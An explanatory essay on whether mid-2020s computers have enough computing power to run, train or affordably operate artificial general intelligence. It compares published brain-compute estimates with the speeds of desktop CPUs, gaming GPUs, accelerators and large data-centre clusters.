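# Is the hardware of the mid-2020s enough for artificial general intelligence?

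## What it means for hardware to be enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of intellectual work humans can. People who study it disagree about how much computing power it would take, and so about whether the computers of the mid-2020s are already powerful enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued that 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, within reach of one gaming computer, would be more than enough to run an AGI. At the time, the median forecast of a similar quantity by 108 people on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 3 × 10¹⁷, three thousand times as much.

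Some of that gap comes from a real dispute about brains and algorithms, and some from people meaning different things by "enough" and "AGI".

### Running, training and affording

Hardware is enough to *run* AGI if it can operate one finished human-level system at about human speed. It is enough to *train* AGI if it can produce such a system within months or a few years. It is enough to run AGI *at a competitive price* if an hour of the system's work costs no more than an hour of a person's.

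Byrnes estimates the hardware needed to run an AGI, assuming that someone already knows how to build it and has spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. One can accept his estimate and still think that training the system is out of reach. He notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower when he derives it from brains than when he extrapolates from language models, and he has no great explanation for the difference.

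In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak assumes, for the sake of argument, that enlarging the language models of 2022 would be enough for AGI. He considers a model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A person speaks about 200 tokens (word fragments) a minute. To match that pace, the model must run roughly 10,000 times an hour, once per token. At about one operation per parameter per run, that is about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Barak then allows for silent thought, and for drafting several answers and keeping the best, which raises the count to between 100,000 and a million runs an hour, or at most 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Existing hardware can run this model, since one data-centre chip of 2025 is rated for that speed and about 35 of them could hold the parameters at one byte each.

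Training it is much harder, because a larger model also needs more text to learn from, so the cost grows with the square of the size. Barak starts from $5 million for GPT-3, which has roughly 100 billion parameters, and estimates $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. He thinks a system that costs more than $100 billion to train may never get built.

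Barak estimates that using the ten-trillion-parameter model would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, and he judges $1,000 too expensive to replace workers at scale. This is the least certain of his numbers. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that then rented for about $1 an hour, would do the same work for $1 to $10 an hour if it ran at its advertised speed. Barak multiplies by a hundred because speeds in practice looked far lower. One of his measurements probably overstates the loss of speed because it comes from BERT, which reads a whole passage in a single run, while GPT-3 produces one token per run. He also cites OpenAI's prices for GPT-3, which suggest lower speeds too but include any profit the company made.

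Mid-2020s hardware can easily run a model with ten trillion parameters, but training it would cost about as much as anyone would pay, and running it may or may not cost less than employing a worker. The hardware can also run a model with a hundred trillion parameters on a few hundred chips, but on Barak's figures nobody could afford to train it.

### Operations, cores and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Training a system takes a certain total of FLOP, which a slow machine can reach by working longer, but running the system at human speed requires a minimum number of FLOP/s.

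A processor's peak speed is its number of cores times its clock speed times the operations each core performs per clock cycle (AMD, 2025). AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a desktop chip, has 16 cores that run at 4.3 billion cycles per second. Chips and Cheese's *Zen 5's AVX-512 Frequency Behavior* puts each core of this design at 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, which gives the chip a peak of 4.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A user in the forum thread *AVX_512 support* measured about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s on another chip with 16 such cores, so a favourable test can come close to the peak. Most real workloads do not, and the share of the peak that a workload achieves is called its utilisation.

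Claims that home machines need more cores are ambiguous, because "core" has two meanings. A core of a central processing unit (CPU) is an independent processor that can do 32 multiplications and 32 additions per cycle. A CUDA core, Nvidia's name for a unit in its graphics processing units (GPUs), is a single arithmetic lane that does one of each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, has 21,760 CUDA cores. That is 1,360 times the core count of the 16-core Ryzen, but the card is about 24 times as fast on 32-bit numbers. It also has tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and AI programs mostly use those.

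An accelerator is a data-centre chip that takes this specialisation further. John Hennessy of Stanford reports in *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026) that control circuits take up 30% of the area of an Intel Skylake CPU core, and arithmetic circuits 21%. In the second version of Google's TPU, an accelerator, control takes up 2% and arithmetic 39%. A cluster is a group of many accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

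A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Fewer bits mean coarser arithmetic, more operations per second and less memory per parameter. For the RTX 5090, NVIDIA lists about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32 bits, 2.1 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits on the tensor cores, 4.2 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits (twice that if the chip also keeps its running totals in a coarser format) and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. Sparsity, a feature that skips numbers that are zero, doubles the last figure to 3.4 × 10¹⁵. The listed speeds for this one card therefore differ by a factor of 32. That is one and a half orders of magnitude, out of the two in the hundredfold speed-up that some people think AGI requires. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell In-Depth* predicts that the loss of quality at 4 bits should be negligible in many consumer uses, provided that developers adapt the model to the format. It is unknown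 whether that would hold for a system at the level of a human expert.

### The machines of the mid-2020s

The table gives peak speeds without sparsity. Memory capacity limits the size of the model a chip can hold. Bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read that memory, and it often limits a language model's speed before arithmetic speed does.

| Machine | Peak FLOP/s (precision) | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price |
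|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU: AMD Ryzen 9 9950X | 4.4 × 10¹² (32-bit) | up to 256 GB | 90 GB/s | 170 W | $649 at launch |
| Consumer GPU: Nvidia RTX 5090 | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ (8-bit) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W | $1,999 |
| Accelerator: Nvidia B300 | 5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W | about $68,000 |
| Largest cluster: Colossus 2, August 2026 | 2.2 × 10²¹ (8-bit) | about 116 million GB | about 3.5 million TB/s | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |

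The Ryzen's memory limit comes from BuildCores' *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X*, its price comes from TechSpot's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X*, and its bandwidth follows from the memory speed that TechPowerUp lists. The gaming card's price comes from HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Specs*. Byrnes bases his claim on the card's predecessor, the RTX 4090, which reaches 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 8 bits and has 24 GB of memory, 1 TB/s of bandwidth and a power rating of 450 W.

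Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives the B300's power draw and lists its speed as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 8 bits, apparently with sparsity. Half that speed agrees with the chip counts in *AI data centers updates* (2026), a change log from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The B300's price is a median of sellers' asking prices from Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*, and it includes the chip's share of an eight-chip server.

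Colossus 2 is SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Its speed, power and cost are estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Its memory and bandwidth are calculated from the chip counts in a company filing that Epoch AI cites, which lists about 110,000 chips of the B200 generation and at least 330,000 of the B300. Epoch AI expects its computing estimates for record-holding sites like this one to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value four times out of five. It also warns that the largest data centre need not be the largest training cluster, since an owner may divide a site among several jobs. Three companies use Colossus 2. The site is still growing, and a later Epoch AI ranking lists it at 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

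The cluster is nearly seven orders of magnitude faster than the gaming card. Running at its 8-bit peak, the card would take a year to complete 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Colossus 2 at its peak completes in six seconds. A home computer could therefore be fast enough to run AGI but far too slow to train it.

### Where people set the bar

The lowest bar in common use is a fixed set of tests. Barak describes one version, which requires perfect scores on school and IQ tests and passing the Turing test, but dismisses it as a "parlor trick" because earlier researchers wrongly took championship chess as a sign of general intelligence. Hennessy uses a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, to measure AGI, which he equates with broad reasoning at the level of human experts. The exam has 2,500 difficult problems, and the best score in January 2026 was below 40%.

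Barak prefers to define AGI economically, as a system that performs as an above-average worker in many industries, counting only remote jobs to leave out robotics. He also lists a version in which AI has actually replaced or transformed a large part of human work. To meet that definition, AI would also have to be affordable, since employers won't deploy AI that costs too much.

Byrnes's human-level AGI can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found computer science. Physical work is another requirement. In a 1970 interview that Barak quotes, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human by the end of that decade, and his examples of what it would do included reading Shakespeare and greasing a car. These requirements are separate, since a system could do physics at von Neumann's level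 without being able to use hands.

A higher standard can raise the hardware requirement in several ways, and Barak gives rough numbers for them. A job, unlike a test question, takes many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it does so in 82%. Going from 95% to 99% means making a fifth as many errors, and Barak expects this to take more than five times the resources. A worker must also remember events from last week and last year. GPT-3 could take in about three pages of text, and in the standard design of language models, a hundred times more text requires ten thousand times more computation, though in some variants computation grows almost in proportion to the text. Physical work is difficult partly because of training, since a robot's actions change its surroundings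 and it cannot restart the world millions of times as a chess program restarts a game.

A stricter definition of AGI does not always come with a higher hardware estimate. Byrnes sets a much higher bar than the Metaculus question did, yet his estimate is much lower. He suspects that the forecasters had in mind a very large language model that would pass their test by brute force. His own AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and he expects it to need little computing power once they exist. Both estimates could be right as guesses about different designs. They conflict only if they describe the least hardware that could ever do the job, because a machine that could run Byrnes's system would presumably pass the Metaculus test too.

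### Four positions

A compute gap, the required speed divided by the speed available, puts such claims on a common scale. The Metaculus median leaves the RTX 5090 short by almost three orders of magnitude, and Colossus 2 exceeds it by almost four. Much of the disagreement about hardware falls into four positions, which differ in the machine they have in mind as well as in the number:

- Processors must become about a hundred times faster, or home computers must gain many more cores, before they can run AGI.
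- A gaming computer can already run AGI, and only the right algorithm is missing.
- Today's data centres are enough to train and run AGI, whatever a home computer can do.
- AGI needs more computing power than existing machines have, and chips will stop improving before they can supply it.

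## The view that computers must become about a hundred times faster

Many people who doubt that existing computers can run AGI think the machines are too slow by a factor of about a hundred. Their argument has three premises:

1. A program needs at least R operations per second to think as well and as fast as a person.
2. The machine in question supplies H operations per second.
3. R is about a hundred times H.

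If all three are true, AGI cannot run on that machine, however good the program is, and will require faster hardware.

The general idea is an old one. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, reported that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, but researchers didn't know how to program them. When a program needed far more computation than a person to do a task equally well, he blamed the designer's poor understanding of the task. His example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which he thought made up for a missing mental mechanism by doing many millions of times as much computation.

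Few people have argued in print that computers are exactly a hundred times too slow, but several published estimates imply something close to it. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. That is 120 times the speed of the RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's argument, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32 bits. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, puts the requirement higher, at 10²⁴ FLOP a year for the hardest tasks. That is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or roughly a hundred times what the same card does at 8 bits. The model also allows for a hundredfold error either way, and at the low end one card would be enough. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* thinks that a brain-sized network would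 need a hundred RTX 4090s, but for their memory rather than their speed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, arrive at a similar number, but for the price of human-level work, which they want below $25 an hour. Kurzweil's number is for the speed of one card. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient and energy-efficient than brains. They also consider it 80% likely that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. If it needed a thousandth, computers would still have to become a hundred times cheaper to run.

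All these estimates start from the brain, which is a problem for premise 1. Even if a certain amount of computation is enough for a brain, a better design might need much less, so Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound. The *GATE* model instead takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure that Joe Carlsmith estimated for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient and software will probably be less so. This is the best defence of the premise, but it makes the premise a claim about the programs that people are likely to write, and a better program could prove it wrong.

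### Faster than which machine?

The size of the shortfall also depends on the machine. To compare machines, one can write the compute gap as

compute gap = log₁₀ [ R / (H × u × n) ]

where H is the peak speed of one chip, u is its utilisation and n is the number of chips. A gap of 2 means that the hardware is a hundred times too slow, and a gap of zero or less means that it is fast enough.

If the requirement is Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ operations per second, one RTX 4090 at its full 32-bit speed leaves a gap of 2.1 orders of magnitude. If the program achieves only 30% of that speed, the gap is 2.6, a factor of 400. A server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, also at 30% but with 8-bit numbers, leaves a gap of −0.1, which means it is slightly faster than required. Sellers ask about $540,000 for such a server. People who agree on the requirement can therefore disagree about whether computers are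 hundreds of times too slow or already fast enough.

The same slogan can also stand for very different requirements, depending on which computer the speaker has in mind.

| Starting machine | Peak FLOP/s | A hundred times that | Existing hardware with that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X, a 16-core desktop CPU | 4.4 × 10¹² (32-bit) | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | About five RTX 4090s at 32 bits |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8.3 × 10¹³ (32-bit) | 8.3 × 10¹⁵ | Two B300s at 8 bits |
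| B300 accelerator | 5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | A hundred B300s |
| Colossus 2 data centre | 2.2 × 10²¹ (8-bit) | 2.2 × 10²³ | None |

An older 16-core processor that does half as many operations per cycle peaks at about 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and a hundred times that is about the speed of three RTX 4090s. If the view is that an office computer must become a hundred times faster, a hobbyist could already build the required machine. At the other end of the table, a hundred times the speed of Colossus 2 is over two hundred times the higher of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for the brain. Some estimates do go that high. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for simulating a human brain, depending on how much biological detail the simulation must include. But an AGI need not be a copy of a brain, so these estimates are not requirements for AGI.

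The second row is the most interesting because it compares a real estimate for the brain with a computer that people have at home. Even there, the answer depends on precision. At 8 bits, the RTX 4090 is 30 times too slow for Kurzweil's figure, rather than 120 times.

*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the research group AI Impacts, compares the price of hardware with the wage of a person who earns $100 an hour. Over the three years that a computer typically lasts, that wage would buy $2.6 million of hardware. AI Impacts put the brain at 1 × 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so to compete with the person, hardware had to deliver between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 delivered between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰. Depending on which ends of the ranges one compares, that was between seven times what was necessary and 1/430 of it. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware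 was already good enough.

At its list price, the RTX 5090 delivers 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits, which is within the required range, and 2 × 10¹¹ at 8 bits, which is above it. These figures somewhat overstate the card's value, since they leave out the rest of the computer and the electricity and assume full utilisation. Another problem with the comparison is that AI Impacts derived its brain figure by estimating how fast the brain moves signals and converting that into arithmetic. AI Impacts' earlier *Brain performance in TEPS* priced the communication directly, at between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, against a target of $100. By that measure computers were between 47 and 1,700 times too expensive, so it was reasonable at the time to believe in a hundredfold shortfall.

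### Clock speed, cores and throughput

A computer's throughput, the number of operations it completes per second, can rise with its clock speed, its number of cores or the work each core does per cycle. R and H in the argument are throughputs. People who state the view often talk about processors or cores instead, and the distinction matters because adding cores can raise a computer's throughput without making any single core faster.

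Clock speed has barely risen since the mid-2000s. A chip's heat output grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, manufacturers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. This stopped working at around one volt, because transistors never switch off completely. Cutting the leakage current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts at room temperature, so a transistor run at much less than one volt either leaks badly or switches slowly. Ted Sanders spent years of doctoral research on technologies that might get round this limit, and he and his coauthor Allyn-Feuer see no real successor to the transistor.

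In 2004, Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second, and the Ryzen 9 9950X has a base speed of 4.3 billion. At a hundred times that speed, or 430 billion cycles per second, light would travel 0.7 millimetres per cycle, so a signal could not cross the chip before the next cycle began. Manufacturers instead used their extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes at length in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, dates this change to the early 2000s and says that makers of graphics chips used their extra transistors almost entirely for parallelism.

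AGI probably doesn't need a higher clock speed either. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 firings per second, seven orders of magnitude below the clock speed of a 2 GHz chip. People recognise faces and understand words in about half a second, which is long enough for a chain of only about a hundred neurons to fire one after another at that rate. The brain therefore does these tasks with few steps in sequence and an enormous number in parallel.

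So the case for many more cores looks better than the case for a faster clock. McCarthy was cool about parallel machines, which he thought offered speed and nothing else, at the price of awkward programming. How much speed they offer depends on the program. Suppose that a share s of a program's running time on one core consists of steps that must happen in order, and that the rest divides perfectly among N cores. Then Amdahl's law gives

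speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a fraction s of a program's running time on one core is spent on sequential steps, adding cores can never speed it up by more than a factor of 1/s. A program with a sequential share of 5% can therefore never run more than 20 times faster than on one core. A hundredfold speed-up requires s to be below 1%, and at exactly 1%, a hundred cores give a speed-up of only about 50. The condition is stricter when the starting point is a 16-core computer, because those cores already provide part of the possible gain. To run a hundred times faster than on that computer by adding cores alone, a program must have a sequential share below about 0.06%.

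Most ordinary software falls far short of this, but neural networks can meet it. Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Every number in the new list is a weighted sum of the old ones, and no sum depends on any other. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs requires 100 million multiplications, which a chip with enough arithmetic units could do all at once. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (Barak rounds this to 100 billion) and performs about one multiplication per parameter for each token. If it does these multiplications in 200 sequential stages, each stage contains about 875 million that could happen at the same time. However, memory becomes too slow to supply the arithmetic units with data well before a chip has that many.

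A model's layers have to run in sequence, because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the resulting delay. A typical language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two large multiplications in sequence, and a GPU needs to spend about 100 microseconds on each multiplication to come near its advertised speed. That makes at least 20 milliseconds per token, or 40 million cycles of a 2 GHz chip. The model also has to finish each token before starting the next, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

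Still, 20 milliseconds per token is 3,000 tokens a minute, fifteen times the speaking rate that Barak assumed. His most generous allowance for silent thought and discarded drafts, a million runs an hour, would require about six such chains in parallel. More chips can run these chains, since drafts don't depend on one another. Training is even easier to divide up because the text already exists, so the program can work on every token of a passage at once and send different passages to different chips.

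The number of cores is a poor measure of whether hardware is adequate. In *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, a thread on the forum of Numenta, a company that models AI on the cortex, one participant pointed to clusters of Cerebras CS-2 machines with hundreds of millions of cores. He expected them to have far more cores than the brain has minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. The cortex has about 20 billion neurons, about a hundred to a minicolumn, which makes some 200 million minicolumns, so the two counts are closer than he suggested. The comparison is of little use anyway, because nobody knows how much work a core would have to do to replace a minicolumn. His broader advice to stop worrying about hardware is reasonable at least for the number of cores.

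### What happened after earlier hundredfold gains

People have believed in a shortfall of this size before, and computers have since closed it. In December 1997, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that human-level AI would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's work on the retina, and the upper one from counting signals between neurons. By the lower figure, the fastest supercomputer was 67 times too slow, which is similar to the shortfall that the hundredfold view now attributes to a home computer.

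Bostrom assumed that computing speed would double every 12 to 18 months, and predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both predictions were correct. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, a 170-fold gain in under eight years. In a postscript that month, Bostrom noted that it had passed Moravec's estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists the American supercomputer El Capitan at more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, fifteen times Bostrom's upper figure.

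Bostrom had not said that fast hardware would be enough. He thought AI laboratories might get machines of that speed up to ten years after the first supercomputers reached it, and he guessed that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about how the brain works. He also saw in 2000 that the gains were coming from parallelism rather than faster processors, and proposed tracking how much computing a fixed sum buys.

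The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, published a similar estimate for home computers in 2009, taken from the 2007 book *Beyond AI*. It put a top PC of 2007 at about 10¹¹ operations per second and the brain at 10¹⁶, a gap of five orders of magnitude. At the usual rate of progress, cheap computers would catch up in the late 2020s. The book's author added two lower figures for the brain, about 3 × 10¹³ after Moravec and 10¹¹ after Marvin Minsky, who insisted that existing computers were already fast enough. His own best guess was Moravec's figure, which a $1,000 machine would reach around 2020. Two years later he admitted that he had not foreseen how good graphics cards would become. They already offered about 2 × 10¹² operations per second for $500, so a hobbyist could afford a machine that reached Moravec's figure.

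On the same scale, the RTX 4090 is rated 13.9 at 32 bits, which is above Moravec's level and two orders of magnitude below 16. The shortfall of a home computer has therefore shrunk from the five orders of magnitude in *Beyond AI* to a factor of a hundred. This gap exists only if one accepts 16, the highest of the book's three ratings.

None of these machines became an AGI when it reached the speed in question. This is what McCarthy would have expected, and it counts against the view that hardware is the only obstacle. But it doesn't refute the premise that AGI needs at least R operations per second, because people may have lacked the necessary program, or R may be higher than Bostrom's figures.

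There is also some evidence that hardware was holding programmers back. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. One possible reason, suggested by language models, is that training a program can take far more computing power than running it at human speed. To keep up with human speech, GPT-3 must run 10,000 times an hour, which takes only about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Leaving memory aside, Blue Gene/L could already do about 500 times that in 2005. But training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, according to a commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, and Blue Gene/L would have needed 37 years for that at full speed. A machine a hundred times faster would have needed four and a half months. GPT-3 was not an AGI, but someone who said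 in 2005 that computers were a hundred times too slow for such a program would have been roughly right about training it, though not about running it.

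## The view that a gaming computer is already enough

Byrnes thinks a gaming computer could already run AGI, much as Blue Gene/L could have run GPT-3 long before anyone trained it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI that does science as well as von Neumann, at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

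Both claims refer to a time three years after the method for building such an AGI becomes common knowledge. Byrnes would allow less time if AGIs helped with the work, and more if only a few people knew the method.

The weaker claim allows ten more years of chip development and requires only a fifth of the speed, but his doubt falls only from 25% to 15%. If he were mainly worried about a small miscalculation, these easier terms would remove most of his doubt, so he must be mainly worried about a large one.

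### From synapses to a graphics card

The argument starts from the brain's computation as an upper bound on what AGI needs. Some people expect AGI to need far less, because evolution hardly ever selected for writing code or inventing technology. Others expect programs to remain far less efficient than brains for a long time, because evolution had so many lifetimes to tune the brain. Byrnes mostly rejects this pessimism, since he thinks a small team could work out the fine details by trial and error. But he also doesn't expect cleverer designs to need far less computation than the brain. When someone proposes one, he usually thinks the brain already uses it or something better.

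He does expect some savings. Leaving out things like the sense of smell might save a factor of two. He also thinks the cerebellum, which contains half the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for how slowly neurons send signals, a problem chips don't have.

To put a number on the brain, he counts spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another through junctions called synapses. Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP for each. Byrnes narrows both ranges:

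10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Carlsmith's upper figure is based on 10¹⁵ synapses. Byrnes traces that number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that rounded several values up and treated every neuron as a pyramidal cell, a type with thousands of synapses. On the computation needed per spike, he points to a paper that models part of what a pyramidal cell does with its inputs as a few AND and OR operations, which would take much less than one FLOP. He suspects the cell does other things too, so he treats the paper only as suggestive.

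Carlsmith's ranges multiply out to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 32-bit precision, one RTX 4090 is eight times faster than the lowest figure and 1,200 times slower than the highest. Byrnes lowers the top of the range to 10¹⁴, which removes a possible shortfall of three orders of magnitude. He bases this on judgements about neuroscience on which Carlsmith preferred to stay cautious.

For an AGI that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the card is slightly too slow at 32 bits and just fast enough at 8 bits if the program achieves about 30% utilisation. But Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound, because he thinks an AGI wouldn't have to simulate neurons.

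### Simulating neurons or doing what they do

A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the chip of a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip does the multiplication. The laptop then has to track thousands of transistors and wires as their states change, so it takes orders of magnitude longer to get the same answer.

Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons would be wasteful in the same way. Once people understand what the neurons compute, they can write a program that computes it directly. He would therefore feel comfortable dividing the requirement by about a hundred, though he admits he gives no justification for the number. That would reduce it to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s.

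In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 million cycles per second. According to a 2011 article he cites, a programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed with 3 billion cycles per second, a thousand times as many. PCs of the 1990s had already run the same games at 25 million cycles per second, using cruder imitations that needed patches for particular games and sometimes got pixels wrong. That is 1/120 of the clock speed, close to Byrnes's factor of a hundred, although a PC of 2011 also did more work per cycle. Another program simulates each transistor in old games, and the fastest computer of 2011 could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, in real time that way.

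The examples show that the saving can be large, but they are a poor guide to how large it would be for a brain. Engineers designed the calculator to multiply, so anything that multiplies correctly can replace it. The people who wrote the cruder console programs knew the games and could leave out whatever players wouldn't notice. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain computes, so nobody knows which details a program could leave out.

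Byrnes may also be counting part of the saving in computation twice. One FLOP per spike is already a crude model of a neuron that leaves out the chemistry of the synapse and the shape of the cell. Much of the saving in the calculator example comes from dropping that kind of detail. Any further saving would have to come from replacing whole circuits, for example by treating a minicolumn as a single unit instead of building it from a hundred artificial neurons.

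A commenter under Byrnes's post accepts his count of spikes but thinks a graphics card would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to reproduce them. Each neuron connects to only a few of its neighbours, and most connections are silent at any given moment, so the brain does little work for them. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full blocks of numbers, and here most of the numbers would be zeros. The commenter therefore counts 10¹⁵ connections instead of 10¹⁴ and assumes the card must process all of them a hundred times a second. By that count, an RTX 4090 is 300 times too slow at 8 bits, and Nvidia's sparsity feature would at best halve the shortfall.

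If an AGI has to copy the brain's wiring, the commenter's figure is probably more realistic than Byrnes's and a gaming computer isn't enough, but if a program can do the same work with a layout that suits the graphics card, the commenter's objection fails. The examples of the calculator and the console don't show which of these is true.

### How the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand

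Byrnes lists the most plausible ways in which he could be wrong by three orders of magnitude or more, roughly from the most to the least likely:

- Researchers miss a principle that lets the brain save a lot of computation. They build AGI by brute force instead, and a few years later they still haven't found the principle.
- He, or everybody, has overlooked something else.
- He is wrong about how little information a brain stores, and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, as a count of synapses would suggest.
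- Researchers find an algorithm in which a small part does all the work, and nobody works out which part it is.

The last of these has a precedent. Attention, the central mechanism of today's language models, was one component among many for years, until a 2017 paper showed that most of the others were unnecessary. Byrnes thinks three years of widespread interest would be enough for somebody to strip an AGI down in the same way. He also mentions Jacob Cannell's objection that training an AGI would take about a thousand GPUs because of memory, and he lowered his probabilities a little after hearing Cannell's criticism.

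The first possibility on the list is hard to dismiss, because a company that reaches AGI with an enormous machine might never learn how wasteful its method is. Competition would give it a strong reason to look for savings, but it might not find a better principle within three years. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that his hypothetical kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research. He calls this belief unusual and contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. If he is right, three years would be plenty of time to find a better principle. But his guess is hardly independent support for the 75%, since both estimates depend on his view that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple algorithm.

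In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections, both about memory. He had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information. He raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also admitted that he had been careless about the difference between the useful information in a memory and the capacity it needs to learn.

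He did not change his probabilities, saying he had already left room for errors of this kind. That seems a little optimistic about the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. The card could easily hold 10 GB, but at 100 GB most of the information would have to stay in the PC's main memory, which is much slower.

### Claims about much older computers

Byrnes is cautious compared with some others who think that only the software is missing. McCarthy's remark about "the computers of 30 years ago" comes from a set of questions and answers for laymen, which he revised in November 2007. Taken literally, it refers to the machines of 1977. But McCarthy (1999) had already put a version of the text, *What is AI?*, online in November 1999. If that version included the remark, he meant the computers of the late 1960s.

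McCarthy thinks designers don't yet understand thought well enough, but he gives no calculation. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he expects the missing ideas to look obvious afterwards. If AI takes 200 years, he says, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be the explanation of why nobody thought of it 200 years earlier. He points out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which Boole invented 150 years later.

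This is a good reason to think that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. It is weak evidence about hardware, because an idea that is simple to state can still take a great deal of computation to use. For example, in 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of programs for the board game Go scandalous, and blamed it on a missing mechanism: people divide the board into regions, study each one and then consider how the regions affect one another. Less than ten years later, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. McCarthy was right that a better program was possible, but AlphaGo's designers didn't write his mechanism into the program. They trained neural networks on enormous numbers of positions, which would have been hopeless on a computer from the 1970s.

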